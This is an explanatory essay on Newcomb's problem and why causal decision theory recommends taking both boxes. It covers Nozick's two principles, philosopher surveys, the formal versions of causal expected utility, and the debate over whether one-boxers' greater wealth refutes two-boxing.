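# Why causal decision theory takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem

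## Newcomb's problem and the two principles that conflict in it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know the outcome. In the problem, two plausible rules of choice conflict over whether to take $1,000 that is in plain sight. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about which rule to give up, and the disagreement has divided decision theory into two schools. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) leave the $1,000, and followers of causal decision theory (CDT) take it.

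In Newcomb's problem, a person stands before two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. Before she arrived, a being with a long record of correctly predicting such choices predicted hers. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected her to take both. She knows all this, including that the box's contents are already fixed.

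| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing (million inside) | Predictor foresaw two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The player cannot avoid the problem by tossing a coin. Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* includes the further rule that a predictor who foresees a random choice also leaves the opaque box empty.

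The problem is named after William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. He stated it in 1960 and never published it, according to Benford (2010), though he discussed it at length with philosophers and other physicists. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, at a cocktail party. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick calling it "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then made it famous with his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

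### The argument for taking both boxes

The first of Nozick's two principles is dominance, the rule that one should choose an option if it is better in every possible state of the world.

1. The opaque box already holds the million, or it already holds nothing.
2. Nothing the chooser does now can change which of these is true.
3. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000.
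4. If the million is not there, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing.
5. When one option is better in every possible state, and the choice does not affect the state, a rational agent takes that option.

So a rational agent takes both boxes. Whatever the predictor did, she ends up $1,000 better off than she would have been with one.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, so critics have to attack another part of the argument. Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist who wrote to Gardner, doubted that the box has definite contents before anyone opens it, and compared it to an electron that passes through neither one slit nor the other until somebody looks. Nozick, replying to the letters in Gardner's column, answered with a variation in which the far side of the opaque box is glass and someone has been looking through it for a week. This does not seem to change what the chooser should do, and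 it makes it very hard to believe that the contents are still undetermined.

Other readers wondered whether the choice might cause the earlier prediction. Newcomb offered them a variant in which the predictor leaves a number on a slip of paper in the opaque box, and the chooser collects the million only if the number is prime. The puzzle is how anyone could make a number prime by turning down $1,000. Nozick thought a believer in backward causation could answer that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote down, but not whether that number is prime. That seems right, so Newcomb's puzzle does not refute backward causation, but the usual statement of the problem excludes it.

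The principle applies only if the choice does not affect the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why this proviso is needed, using a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. Suppose passing is worth 100 to him and the effort of studying subtracts 10. Not studying is then better in both states, by 100 to 90 if he passes and by 0 to −10 if he fails. But if studying raises his chance of passing from 20% to 80%, it is worth 70 to him on average, and not studying is worth only 20. The student compared the two acts within each state but ignored the effect of studying on whether he passes.

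One-boxers can argue that dominance may mislead the chooser in the same way, since her act and the contents of the opaque box go together just as reliably as studying and passing. Many of Gardner's correspondents held that dominance is legitimate only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that learning which act someone performs would not change one's estimate of the state. Nozick had formulated this restriction in his essay but rejected it because of cases like the following.

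A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will die of it too. T did not carry the gene. People who inherit the gene also inherit a tendency toward the scholarly life. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers graduate school, whether or not he is going to die young. He might still choose baseball, reasoning that becoming an academic would be a sign that S is his father. Nozick called that reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The man's paternity was settled decades ago, so his choice would change only what he and others believe about it.

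Nozick saw a weakness in this example. If the man already feels drawn to scholarship, the feeling is as good a sign of the gene as the choice would be, and once he has taken it into account, the choice may add no further evidence. Still, the example separates signs from causes, which the exam example did not. Studying is both a sign and a cause of passing, while a career in baseball is only a sign of good health. Nozick concluded that dominance fails only where the act influences the state, not where the two are merely correlated.

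This also settles a puzzle about how to draw up the table. Several readers noticed that one can sort the outcomes by whether the predictor was right or wrong, instead of by what is in the box. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and $0. Neither option is better in both columns, so neither dominates. On Nozick's criterion, the chooser has to use the table sorted by contents, because she has no influence over whether the million is in the box. Given what is already in the box, she does influence whether the predictor was right. If the million is there, she makes the prediction true by taking one box and false by taking two.

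Nozick sided with taking both boxes, though not comfortably. He warned against settling a hard case by comparing it to an easy one, since whatever makes the first case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. He thought anyone who offers such a comparison should also explain why the hard case is less clear. He had published the essay partly in the hope that someone would solve the problem and let him stop thinking about it, but after reading more than 650 pages of letters he reported that this had not happened. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that he returned to the problem once more in his 1993 book, *The Nature of Rationality*.

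### The argument for taking one

The second principle is to maximize expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Richard Jeffrey's version of the principle was the one most philosophers knew when Nozick wrote. *Preface to this edition* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) explains that the weights in Jeffrey's version are the agent's degrees of belief, or credences, in each payoff conditional on her performing the act.

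Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The probability that the million is there is then 99% given that the chooser takes one box, and 1% given that she takes both.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The gap is enormous, and it survives a much worse predictor. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is correct. One-boxing has the higher expected value when

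*p* × 1,000,000 > *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, so the condition is 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. If the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, the two options have equal expected value, and if it is more accurate than that, one-boxing has the higher expected value. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sum that the one-boxer gives up. One-boxing comes out ahead as long as the probability of the million is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

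Many of Gardner's readers worked out the .5005 threshold and thought it left nothing to discuss. Nozick remarked that they had assumed each extra dollar to be worth as much as the last. The threshold would be higher for someone who values the first $1,000 a great deal and the rest very little. William Riker, a political scientist, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick disagreed, because two people who make all the same choices among ordinary gambles can still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

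EDT holds that this calculation is the right one. An agent should choose the act that would be the best news, and learning that one has taken only the opaque box is excellent news. CDT holds that an agent should choose the act that she expects to bring about the best outcome, and should ignore whatever the act merely indicates. Its defenders accept expected utility but reject conditional probabilities as the weights, because these reflect correlations as well as causal influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, even though the first toss does not affect the second. The difference rarely matters in ordinary decisions, because the acts that indicate good outcomes are usually the acts that produce them. In Newcomb's problem, however, the act that would be the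 best news is an inferior act that is correlated with a good state but does not promote it.

William Bamberger, an economist, made much the same complaint in one of the letters. He wrote that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, but a given chooser needs to compare the two payoffs open to her. Nozick agreed that this identified the dispute, but he did not think it settled anything, because the two sides disagree about which probabilities a given chooser should use when she works out those payoffs.

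### Who takes which side

Nozick wrote in 1969 that the people he asked split almost evenly, and that each side tended to think the other silly. Gardner presented the problem in *Scientific American* in July 1973, and Nozick's report on readers' letters followed in March 1974. According to Benford, Gardner said the problem had brought in more mail than any other column. According to Gardner's follow-up column, 89 of the first 148 letters favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 13 writers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed ways to cheat, and four argued that the predictor could not exist. Those who chose a side therefore favoured one box by about 2.4 to one. Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, a page on a personal site, incorrectly gives the ratio as three to two, based on the same counts. It also says that Newcomb himself favoured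 taking one box.

The letters show that most of the two-boxers expected to leave with $1,000, not to outwit the predictor, and still thought it right to take both boxes. Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, would have taken both to express a preference for free will, though doing so would probably have cost him a million dollars.

Among professional philosophers, by contrast, taking two boxes is more popular than taking one. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.03% accepted or leaned toward two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned toward one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The total slightly exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. These percentages are shares of 1,071 people. Another 714, or 40% of everyone who completed the survey, skipped the question or said that they did not know the problem well enough.

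Specialists are far less divided. The LessWrong forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks the answers down by field. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favored taking two boxes and 21% favored taking one. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift the 73% by a dozen points in either direction, which would still leave a majority. One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers in only two of the other fields listed, ancient philosophy (17 respondents) and aesthetics (14 respondents).

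The division among philosophers hardly changed between the 2009 and 2020 editions of the survey. The post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, from the same forum, gives the 2009 counts for 931 faculty members: 292 (31.4%) chose two boxes, 198 (21.3%) chose one, and 441 (47.4%) were counted under "other". Bourget and Chalmers, who ran both surveys, warn in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) against comparing these figures with the higher headline percentages for both camps in 2020. The 2020 survey covered a much broader population and made it easier to endorse several answers at once. Its headline percentages also leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, whereas the 2009 percentages counted them under "other". When Bourget and Chalmers recalculated the 2020 results on the 2009 basis, for similar departments, they got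 31.2% for two boxes and 20.1% for one.

Polls like these are good evidence about what philosophers believe, although only 23% of those invited in 2020 completed the survey. They are much weaker evidence about which answer is correct. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their results as a guide to the truth, because they do not know whether philosophy tends to converge on it. The decision theorists' lopsided vote is the best candidate for an exception and deserves some weight, since they know the arguments best. Philosophy undergraduates in the 2009 survey, most of whom took neither side, split 40 to 35 in favour of one box, so two-boxing becomes more common with training. But faculty members have also been through more selection than undergraduates, as *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* acknowledges, and people who already find the causal argument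 convincing may be the ones who specialize in decision theory. The surveys recorded respondents' answers but not how they reached them, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of selection.

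## How causal decision theory reaches the two-boxing verdict

The dominance argument supports taking both boxes without any calculation, but it is little help in most decisions, because no option is better in every state. A general theory needs a formula for expected utility, and Jeffrey's formula gives one-boxing the higher expected utility. Causal decision theorists therefore looked for a formula that would give the same answer as dominance in Newcomb's problem and the same answer as Jeffrey's in ordinary cases. They produced several between 1972 and 1999, and the later ones handle cases that the earliest cannot.

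For example, suppose again that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that the chooser, still undecided, has a credence of 0.1 that she will take one box. She then divides her credence among four possible worlds.

| World | Credence | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box, million inside | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | $1,000,000 |
| One box, nothing inside | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | $0 |
| Both boxes, million inside | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | $1,001,000 |
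| Both boxes, nothing inside | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | $1,000 |

Her credence that the million is there is 0.099 + 0.009, or 0.108.

### Two kinds of expected utility

Robert Stalnaker suggested the first causal formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. He proposed replacing Jeffrey's probability of a state S given an act A with the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would obtain." On his account, such a conditional is true if S holds in the nearest world where the agent does A (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the idea in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, first published in 1978. They began with the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it.

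They distinguished two quantities. V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U measures how effectively the act would promote the agent's goals. If A □→ S stands for "if I did A, S would obtain", and u is the worth of an outcome (here in dollars), then:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A and S)

The chooser cannot affect what is in the opaque box, so the conditionals "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both boxes, the million would be there" are both true exactly when the million is there. The chooser's credence in each is 0.108.

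- One box: 0.108 × $1,000,000 + 0.892 × $0 = $108,000
- Both boxes: 0.108 × $1,001,000 + 0.892 × $1,000 = $109,000

V still gives the evidential values of $990,000 and $11,000.

The $1,000 gap does not depend on the credence chosen for the example. If *c* is the chooser's credence that the million is there, U is 1,000,000*c* for one box. For both boxes it is 1,001,000*c* + 1,000(1 − *c*), or 1,000,000*c* + 1,000. If she became 90% confident that she would take one box, *c* would rise to 0.892, and U would rise to $892,000 for one box and $893,000 for both, still $1,000 apart.

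All this depends on how one reads the conditionals. Suppose someone has taken both boxes and left with $1,000. A friend might tell her, "If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would be a millionaire." She could answer, "If I had taken one box, that box would still have been empty, and I would have nothing." Gallow observes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that many of us can hear both remarks as true. The friend is backtracking, which means reasoning from a different choice to a different past that would have led to it. Causal decision theorists exclude this reading because the chooser has no control over what led up to her choice. They hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever it influences. If they allowed backtracking, U would reproduce the evidential verdict.

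Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, doubts that Gibbard and Harper are entitled to exclude it. If the predictor is right in the actual world and all nearby ones, then the nearest world where a two-boxer takes one box is one where the predictor foresaw this and put the million in. U would then favour taking one box. Gibbard and Harper treat a state as causally independent of a choice if the state would obtain under one act just when it would obtain under the other. Dorst offers a counterexample to that test, in which a woman's only chance to visit the zoo is today. Whether it was true a year ago that she was one year away from going depends on whether she goes today, but her decision today does not cause anything to happen last year.

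This is a good objection to the idea that ordinary counterfactuals reveal what causes what. It is a much weaker objection to two-boxing, since Dorst agrees that the choice does not cause the money to be there. Causal decision theorists therefore need to use their causal beliefs when deciding which worlds count as nearest.

### Factors outside the agent's influence

Brian Skyrms wanted to avoid counterfactuals where he could, because they are so ambiguous. In work published in 1980 and 1982, he divided the facts into those the agent may influence and those outside her influence. Each K in his theory fully describes the causally relevant factors outside her influence. The Ks together make up the K-partition, and exactly one of them is true. Each C is a possible consequence that she may influence.

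U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × u(C and K and A)]

The sum in brackets is the value of the act if K is true. The agent averages these values, weighting each by her credence in K. *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1986) shows that Skyrms departs from Jeffrey only in this weighting. Jeffrey would use the probability of K given the act, so the two theories agree whenever the act is not evidence about K. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has credence 0.108 in the K where the box contains the million and 0.892 in the K where it is empty, so U is again $108,000 for taking one box and $109,000 for taking both.

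The formula also handles chance, which Gibbard and Harper had set aside to keep their exposition simple. Suppose the visible $1,000 is replaced with a ticket that pays $2,000 if a coin lands heads, and nobody tosses the coin unless the chooser takes the ticket. There may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, in which case no conditional of the form "if I took both, I would get this amount" is true. Each such conditional then has a credence of zero, so U for taking both boxes is zero, and the theory favours one box for an absurd reason. Gallow makes the same point with a bet that is sure to lose money. Skyrms's formula needs only the coin's chances. If the million is there, taking both is worth 0.5 × $1,002,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000, or $1,001,000. If it is not, taking both is worth $1,000. The average is $109,000, as before.

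### Dependency hypotheses

Skyrms's formula works only if the agent uses a suitable partition, and critics asked how she is supposed to find one. Ellery Eells complained, as Armendt reports, that she would need a subtler understanding of "outside my influence" and "causally relevant" than a usable theory should demand. Lewis gave a more exact account of what each K must contain in his 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory". It must be a dependency hypothesis, a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. His formula is short:

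U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A)

In the example, the chooser has two dependency hypotheses. Under the first, taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both $1,001,000. Under the second, the amounts would be $0 and $1,000. Her credences in them are 0.108 and 0.892, so she gets the same values for U as before.

A different partition can give a very different answer. Suppose she sorts the worlds by whether the predictor was right. Her credence that it was right is 0.099 + 0.891, or 0.99. With these states, Lewis's formula gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, which are the evidential values. Lewis does not allow her to use these states because, as Nozick noted, her choice influences them, so they are not dependency hypotheses. Lewis also pointed out a more extreme case, in which each state is a set of equally good worlds and every act therefore has the same expected utility.

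Dependency hypotheses can also represent doubts about the set-up. Suppose the chooser suspects that the predictor uses a trapdoor to add or remove the million after she has chosen. This gives her a third hypothesis, under which one box would yield $1,000,000 and both would yield $1,000. One-boxing is $999,000 better if the suspicion is true and $1,000 worse if it is false. One-boxing therefore has the higher U, and causal decision theory recommends it, if her credence in the trapdoor is above 0.001. Armendt notes that Skyrms's partition can represent such doubts too, and Lewis thought the differences among causal theories were small.

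### Imaging

Lewis assumed, with some misgivings, that there is always a fact about what the chances would have been if the agent had acted differently. James Joyce rejected this assumption in his 1999 book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Gallow quotes his example of a child whom someone never had. Joyce thinks there is no fact about what the chances are that she would have become a dentist, because the actual facts do not make any particular number reasonable.

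Joyce, like Howard Sobel before him, used imaging instead. To image on an act, the agent moves her credence in each world where she does not perform it to the most similar worlds where she does. She can divide the credence from one world among several, so she does not need to know exactly what would have happened. The table compares imaging with conditioning, which is used to calculate V.

| World | Original credence | Conditioning on one-boxing | Imaging on one-boxing |
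|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million inside | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.099 + 0.009 = 0.108 |
| One box, nothing inside | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 + 0.891 = 0.892 |
| Both boxes, million inside | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, nothing inside | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on one-boxing discards the two-boxing worlds and multiplies the remaining credences by ten, so they add up to 1 again. Imaging on one-boxing moves the credence of each two-boxing world to the one-boxing world with the same box contents. This leaves her credence in the million at 0.108. Imaging on two-boxing moves credence in the opposite direction, and her credence in the million is still 0.108, so U is $108,000 for one box and $109,000 for both.

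Because imaging assigns credences to whole worlds, Joyce can give a formula that works for every partition. If the chooser images on one-boxing, her credence that the predictor was right is only 0.108, and if she images on two-boxing it is 0.892. Sorting the worlds by whether the predictor was right therefore no longer changes the values. The 0.108 is low, even though she considers the predictor 99% reliable, because she expects to take both boxes and so thinks the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty.

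Imaging gives this result only if worlds with the same box contents count as more similar than worlds where the predictor is right. Joyce lets causal relations guide the transfer of credence, so his method shows how to apply causal beliefs to a choice. Convincing someone who doubts that these beliefs should govern the choice will take a further argument.

### An infallible predictor

Some philosophers who would otherwise take both boxes think one-boxing is plainly right if the predictor cannot be wrong, because the choice then seems to be between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sobel disagreed. A one-boxer is certain to receive the million, but she would still have received $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

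In the example, making the predictor infallible lowers the chooser's credence in the million from 0.108 to 0.1. U is then $100,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Sobel's argument is consistent, since making a prediction more accurate does not give the chooser any influence over it. But it has the awkward consequence that the chooser must give weight to a payoff of $1,001,000 that she is certain nobody will receive.

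### Two-boxing without causal dominance

All these formulas support causal dominance, which is Nozick's dominance principle restricted to states the agent cannot influence. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the principle but still take both boxes. Their counterexample is a game in which a player presses a white or a black button with either hand and receives whatever is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose and left the other empty. It correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5.

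Whatever is in the boxes, the player would get $5 more by pressing a given button with her right hand than with her left. But players who use their right hand average $15 and those who use their left average $50, and Spencer and Wells think she should use her left. This sounds like one-boxer reasoning, but they distinguish Newcomb's problem on the grounds that its chooser knows two boxes would pay more than one, and would still know this after deciding to take both. The button player has no such stable knowledge, because once she settles on pressing white with her right hand, she has reason to think that the $100 is in the black box.

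Spencer and Wells therefore defend a narrower principle. If an agent can know which option would in fact pay the most, and would still know this on the assumption that she chooses it, she should choose it. A one-boxer has to deny that the best option, in light of all the facts, is the one that would pay the most. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes, shows how awkward that is with the example of a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better. The friend would signal "both" whatever she had seen, so the chooser can follow her advice without waiting for the signal. This is a better argument than causal dominance for anyone who would press the button left-handed. Other causal decision theorists can keep causal dominance and accept the lower winnings.

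### Challenges to the premises

Eells and Jeffrey accepted that two-boxing is rational but thought that EDT could recommend it too. Eells argued that the predictor must rely on the causes of the choice, which in a rational agent are her beliefs and desires. If she already knows these by introspection, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice, so her credence in the million is the same given either act. If that credence is 0.108, V and U are both $108,000 for one box and $109,000 for two.

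Philosophers call this the tickle defense. It is most convincing in medical cases like Nozick's inherited disease example, where the man's attraction to scholarship is already as good a sign of the gene as his choice. But Lewis objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, and decision theory should apply to them too. The predictor may also understand the chooser's decision-making better than she does. Eells responded with a version in which the chooser keeps revising her credences as she deliberates. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues that this process would not always lead to the right act, even if it always removed the misleading correlation. So the tickle defense reconciles the two theories in some cases but does not make CDT unnecessary.

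Jeffrey tried another approach, ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the assumption that one has decided to perform it. If the chooser decides to take one box, she should be 99% confident that the million is there, so taking both would be worth $991,000 and taking one $990,000. If she decides to take both, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one $10,000. Only two-boxing is therefore ratifiable. However, these comparisons hold the probability of the million fixed while the act varies, as causal decision theorists recommend.

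Choosing only ratifiable options also leads to bad choices in other cases. Spencer and Wells cite a case from Skyrms with three shells. If the predictor expected the agent to choose shell J, then J holds $1 and the others nothing. If it expected K or L, that shell holds $9, the other of the two holds $10, and J is empty. Only J is ratifiable, because an agent who picks K or L will wish she had picked the other. But an agent who is confident that she will not choose J would be foolish to switch to it.

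Isaac Levi objected to the credence of 0.1 with which the example began, because he held that an agent who is still deliberating has no credences about what she will do. He concluded that both theories misdescribe Newcomb's problem. Joyce replied that CDT does not require such credences, because the chooser can form a credence directly about what is in the opaque box, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever that credence is. Levi's objection is a bigger problem for EDT, because the usual definition of P(S | A) divides by the probability of the act.

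Joyce also thought that deliberators may have credences about their own acts. Bets measure these credences poorly, because betting on an act may change whether one does it, but that doesn't show that the credences don't exist. Jeffrey eventually doubted that people in Newcomb problems could regard themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, answers that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to what causes them. By making up her mind, she creates evidence that can outweigh the earlier correlations.

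Huw Price questioned whether the choice has no effect on the box. On his view, what counts as a cause depends on what a deliberating agent could treat as a means to her ends. He argued from cases of foreknowledge. Suppose a reliable oracle has seen that a woman will win if she bets on tomorrow's toss of a fair coin. Her bet does not seem to influence the coin, but she would be unwise to bet as if her chance of winning were one half. Gallow reports in *Decision and Foreknowledge* that Price took such cases to favour a subjectivist theory of causation. If one-boxing counts as a means to the million from the chooser's standpoint, causal reasoning can recommend one box. Wolfgang Spohn has also argued that CDT favours one-boxing.

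Gallow thinks CDT can handle foreknowledge without such a change. Newcomb's problem also differs from the oracle case, because foreknowledge is caused by the future events themselves, whereas Newcomb's chooser relies on the predictor's past record. Price's view is hardest to accept in Nozick's version with the glass-backed box. An observer who has seen the million in the box for a week cannot regard the coming choice as a way of putting it there. Price would have to hold that the choice makes a difference to the box from the chooser's standpoint but not from the observer's.

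## Whether the greater wealth of one-boxers refutes two-boxing

Causal decision theorists can show that every chooser gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than she would have got by taking one. One-boxers reply by pointing to their greater wealth and asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price 2011) calls this riches objection the best-known argument for evidential decision theory. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes that paper's numbered version, which runs roughly as follows.

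1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers make more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT tells anyone who faces the problem to take the foreseeably worse option.
5. If everyone knows that one-boxing will do better on average, it is rational to take one box.

Two-boxers can hardly deny the first two steps, which follow from the predictor's reliability. They also want the money, and they cannot blame bad luck, because they knew before choosing how people like them usually fare. Most of their replies therefore attack step 5, the inference from greater wealth to greater rationality.

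One could defend that step by saying that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return. But Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the expected return here is V, the evidential expected utility, so this defence assumes that EDT is true. He thinks the objection works better as an inference to the best explanation, on which one-boxers end up richer because they choose well. Two-boxers then have to find a better explanation.

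### Yudkowsky's argument from winning

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for one-boxing in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). He starts from the idea that rational agents should win, where winning means getting whatever they value, including other people's happiness if they value that. He would look at which agents leave with the most money and infer from them what is reasonable, whereas most theorists begin with a conception of reasonable choice and then ask whether it pays.

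Two-boxers often say that the predictor favours irrational people. Yudkowsky thinks this complaint would be fair against a being that paid people for having a certain gene, or for always choosing the option that comes last in the alphabet, and refused to pay anyone who picked the same option for another reason. But Newcomb's predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, however she arrives at that decision. He thinks two-boxers have no excuse, since people can decide as they like.

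He is right that the predictor does not penalize any method of reasoning. Strictly speaking, though, it does not pay for the choice either. Its forecast determines whether the million is in the box, even when the forecast is wrong, so it is paying for whatever it noticed about the person beforehand.

Yudkowsky also imagines that your daughter has a disease that is usually fatal. The transparent box contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may contain one with a 95% chance. He expects you would then care less about being reasonable and more about winning. But a two-boxer wants to save her daughter too. Unless the serums interfere with each other, taking both boxes gives the girl a better chance than taking only the opaque one, whatever it contains.

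### Lewis's reply and the standoff

Gibbard and Harper concluded from the two-boxers' poverty that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will be rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). In his view, the two-boxers never turned down a million, because no million was available when they chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice does not cause the payment.

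Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must accept this moral too. They would have to if a predictor could openly pre-reward whatever they themselves regard as irrational. So he imagined that the predictor now announces it will leave the million if and only if it expects the chooser to perform whichever act is irrational according to EDT. If neither act is, the predictor does not leave the million. The chooser knows all this, and knows that the predictor is as accurate as before.

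This game is impossible. Let *a* be the chooser's credence that the million is there given that she takes one box, and *b* her credence given that she takes both. EDT favours one box exactly when *a* is greater than *b* + 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. There are three cases.

| Supposition | What EDT calls irrational | Credences under the predictor's policy |
|---|---|---|
| *a* < *b* + 0.001 | Taking one box | *a* near 1, *b* near 0 |
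| *a* = *b* + 0.001 | Neither act | *a* and *b* equal, at about 0 |
| *a* > *b* + 0.001 | Taking both boxes | *a* near 0, *b* near 1 |

The credences contradict the supposition in every row. The first row, for example, supposes that EDT recommends against one-boxing, so the predictor leaves the million for people it expects to take one box. But then one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends it, contrary to the supposition.

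Some of Lewis's colleagues suggested a way to avoid the first contradiction. A chooser might be certain that she will do whatever EDT recommends, infer that there is no million for her, and take both boxes to get the $1,000. Her credence in taking one box would then be zero, so *a* would be undefined. Lewis answered that a person who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. Here she is most plausibly unsure which standard of rationality she will follow, so she cannot already be certain that she will follow EDT.

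David Lewis concluded, with regret, that the dispute is a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently disagree, because on their theory, evidential decision theory (EDT), a large enough advertised reward makes the rewarded choice rational. A predictor could therefore enrich people for defying EDT only by surprise, and the two-boxers in Newcomb's problem were not surprised. But this does not favour EDT either. Its followers avoid losing out on advertised rewards because EDT counts the predictor's announcement as a reason for the act, and whether it should do so is the question in dispute.

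Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* (2012) comes close to the reversal that Lewis was looking for. In his example, each person cares only about the money she can spend that day. Each morning she receives $1,000 if she took both boxes the day before and $100 if she took one. She then plays a small Newcomb game, with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. One-boxers usually have $200 a day and two-boxers $1,010. This does not contradict Lewis's proof, because the large payment depends on yesterday's choice, not on a prediction of today's. But it would be unfair for the two-boxers to gloat, since none of them took the second box to get the next day's payment.

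### Rachel and Irene

Many two-boxers say they wish they were one-boxers, which can sound like a concession. Joyce discusses this wish in a dialogue in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. In Joyce's example, a psychologist offers two women $1,000 each, having already put $1,000,000 in the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse. Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it.

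When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel explains that she is the type who takes the money. She knew the psychologist knew this, so $1,000 was the most she was going to get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses it. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, because she is wishing for Irene's options, and this does not commit her to endorsing Irene's choice.

Yudkowsky holds that a rational person never envies someone else's mere choice. Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes if the psychologist rewarded genes, but he thinks she envies only a decision that she was free to make herself. He advises doing the act you envy. That would not have helped Rachel when the offer came, because her account was almost certainly empty and refusing the $1,000 would have left her with nothing. She envies Irene's account, not her choice. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when applied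 to the type of person Rachel should have been before the psychologist made his prediction, but Rachel has already conceded that point.

### Turning the objection against EDT

Suppose that both boxes are transparent and the predictor follows the same policy as before. EDT then agrees with CDT that the chooser should take both, because once she has seen what the boxes hold, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories usually find one box empty. Someone who would leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million usually gets the million. The objection that two-boxers end up poorer therefore applies to EDT as well.

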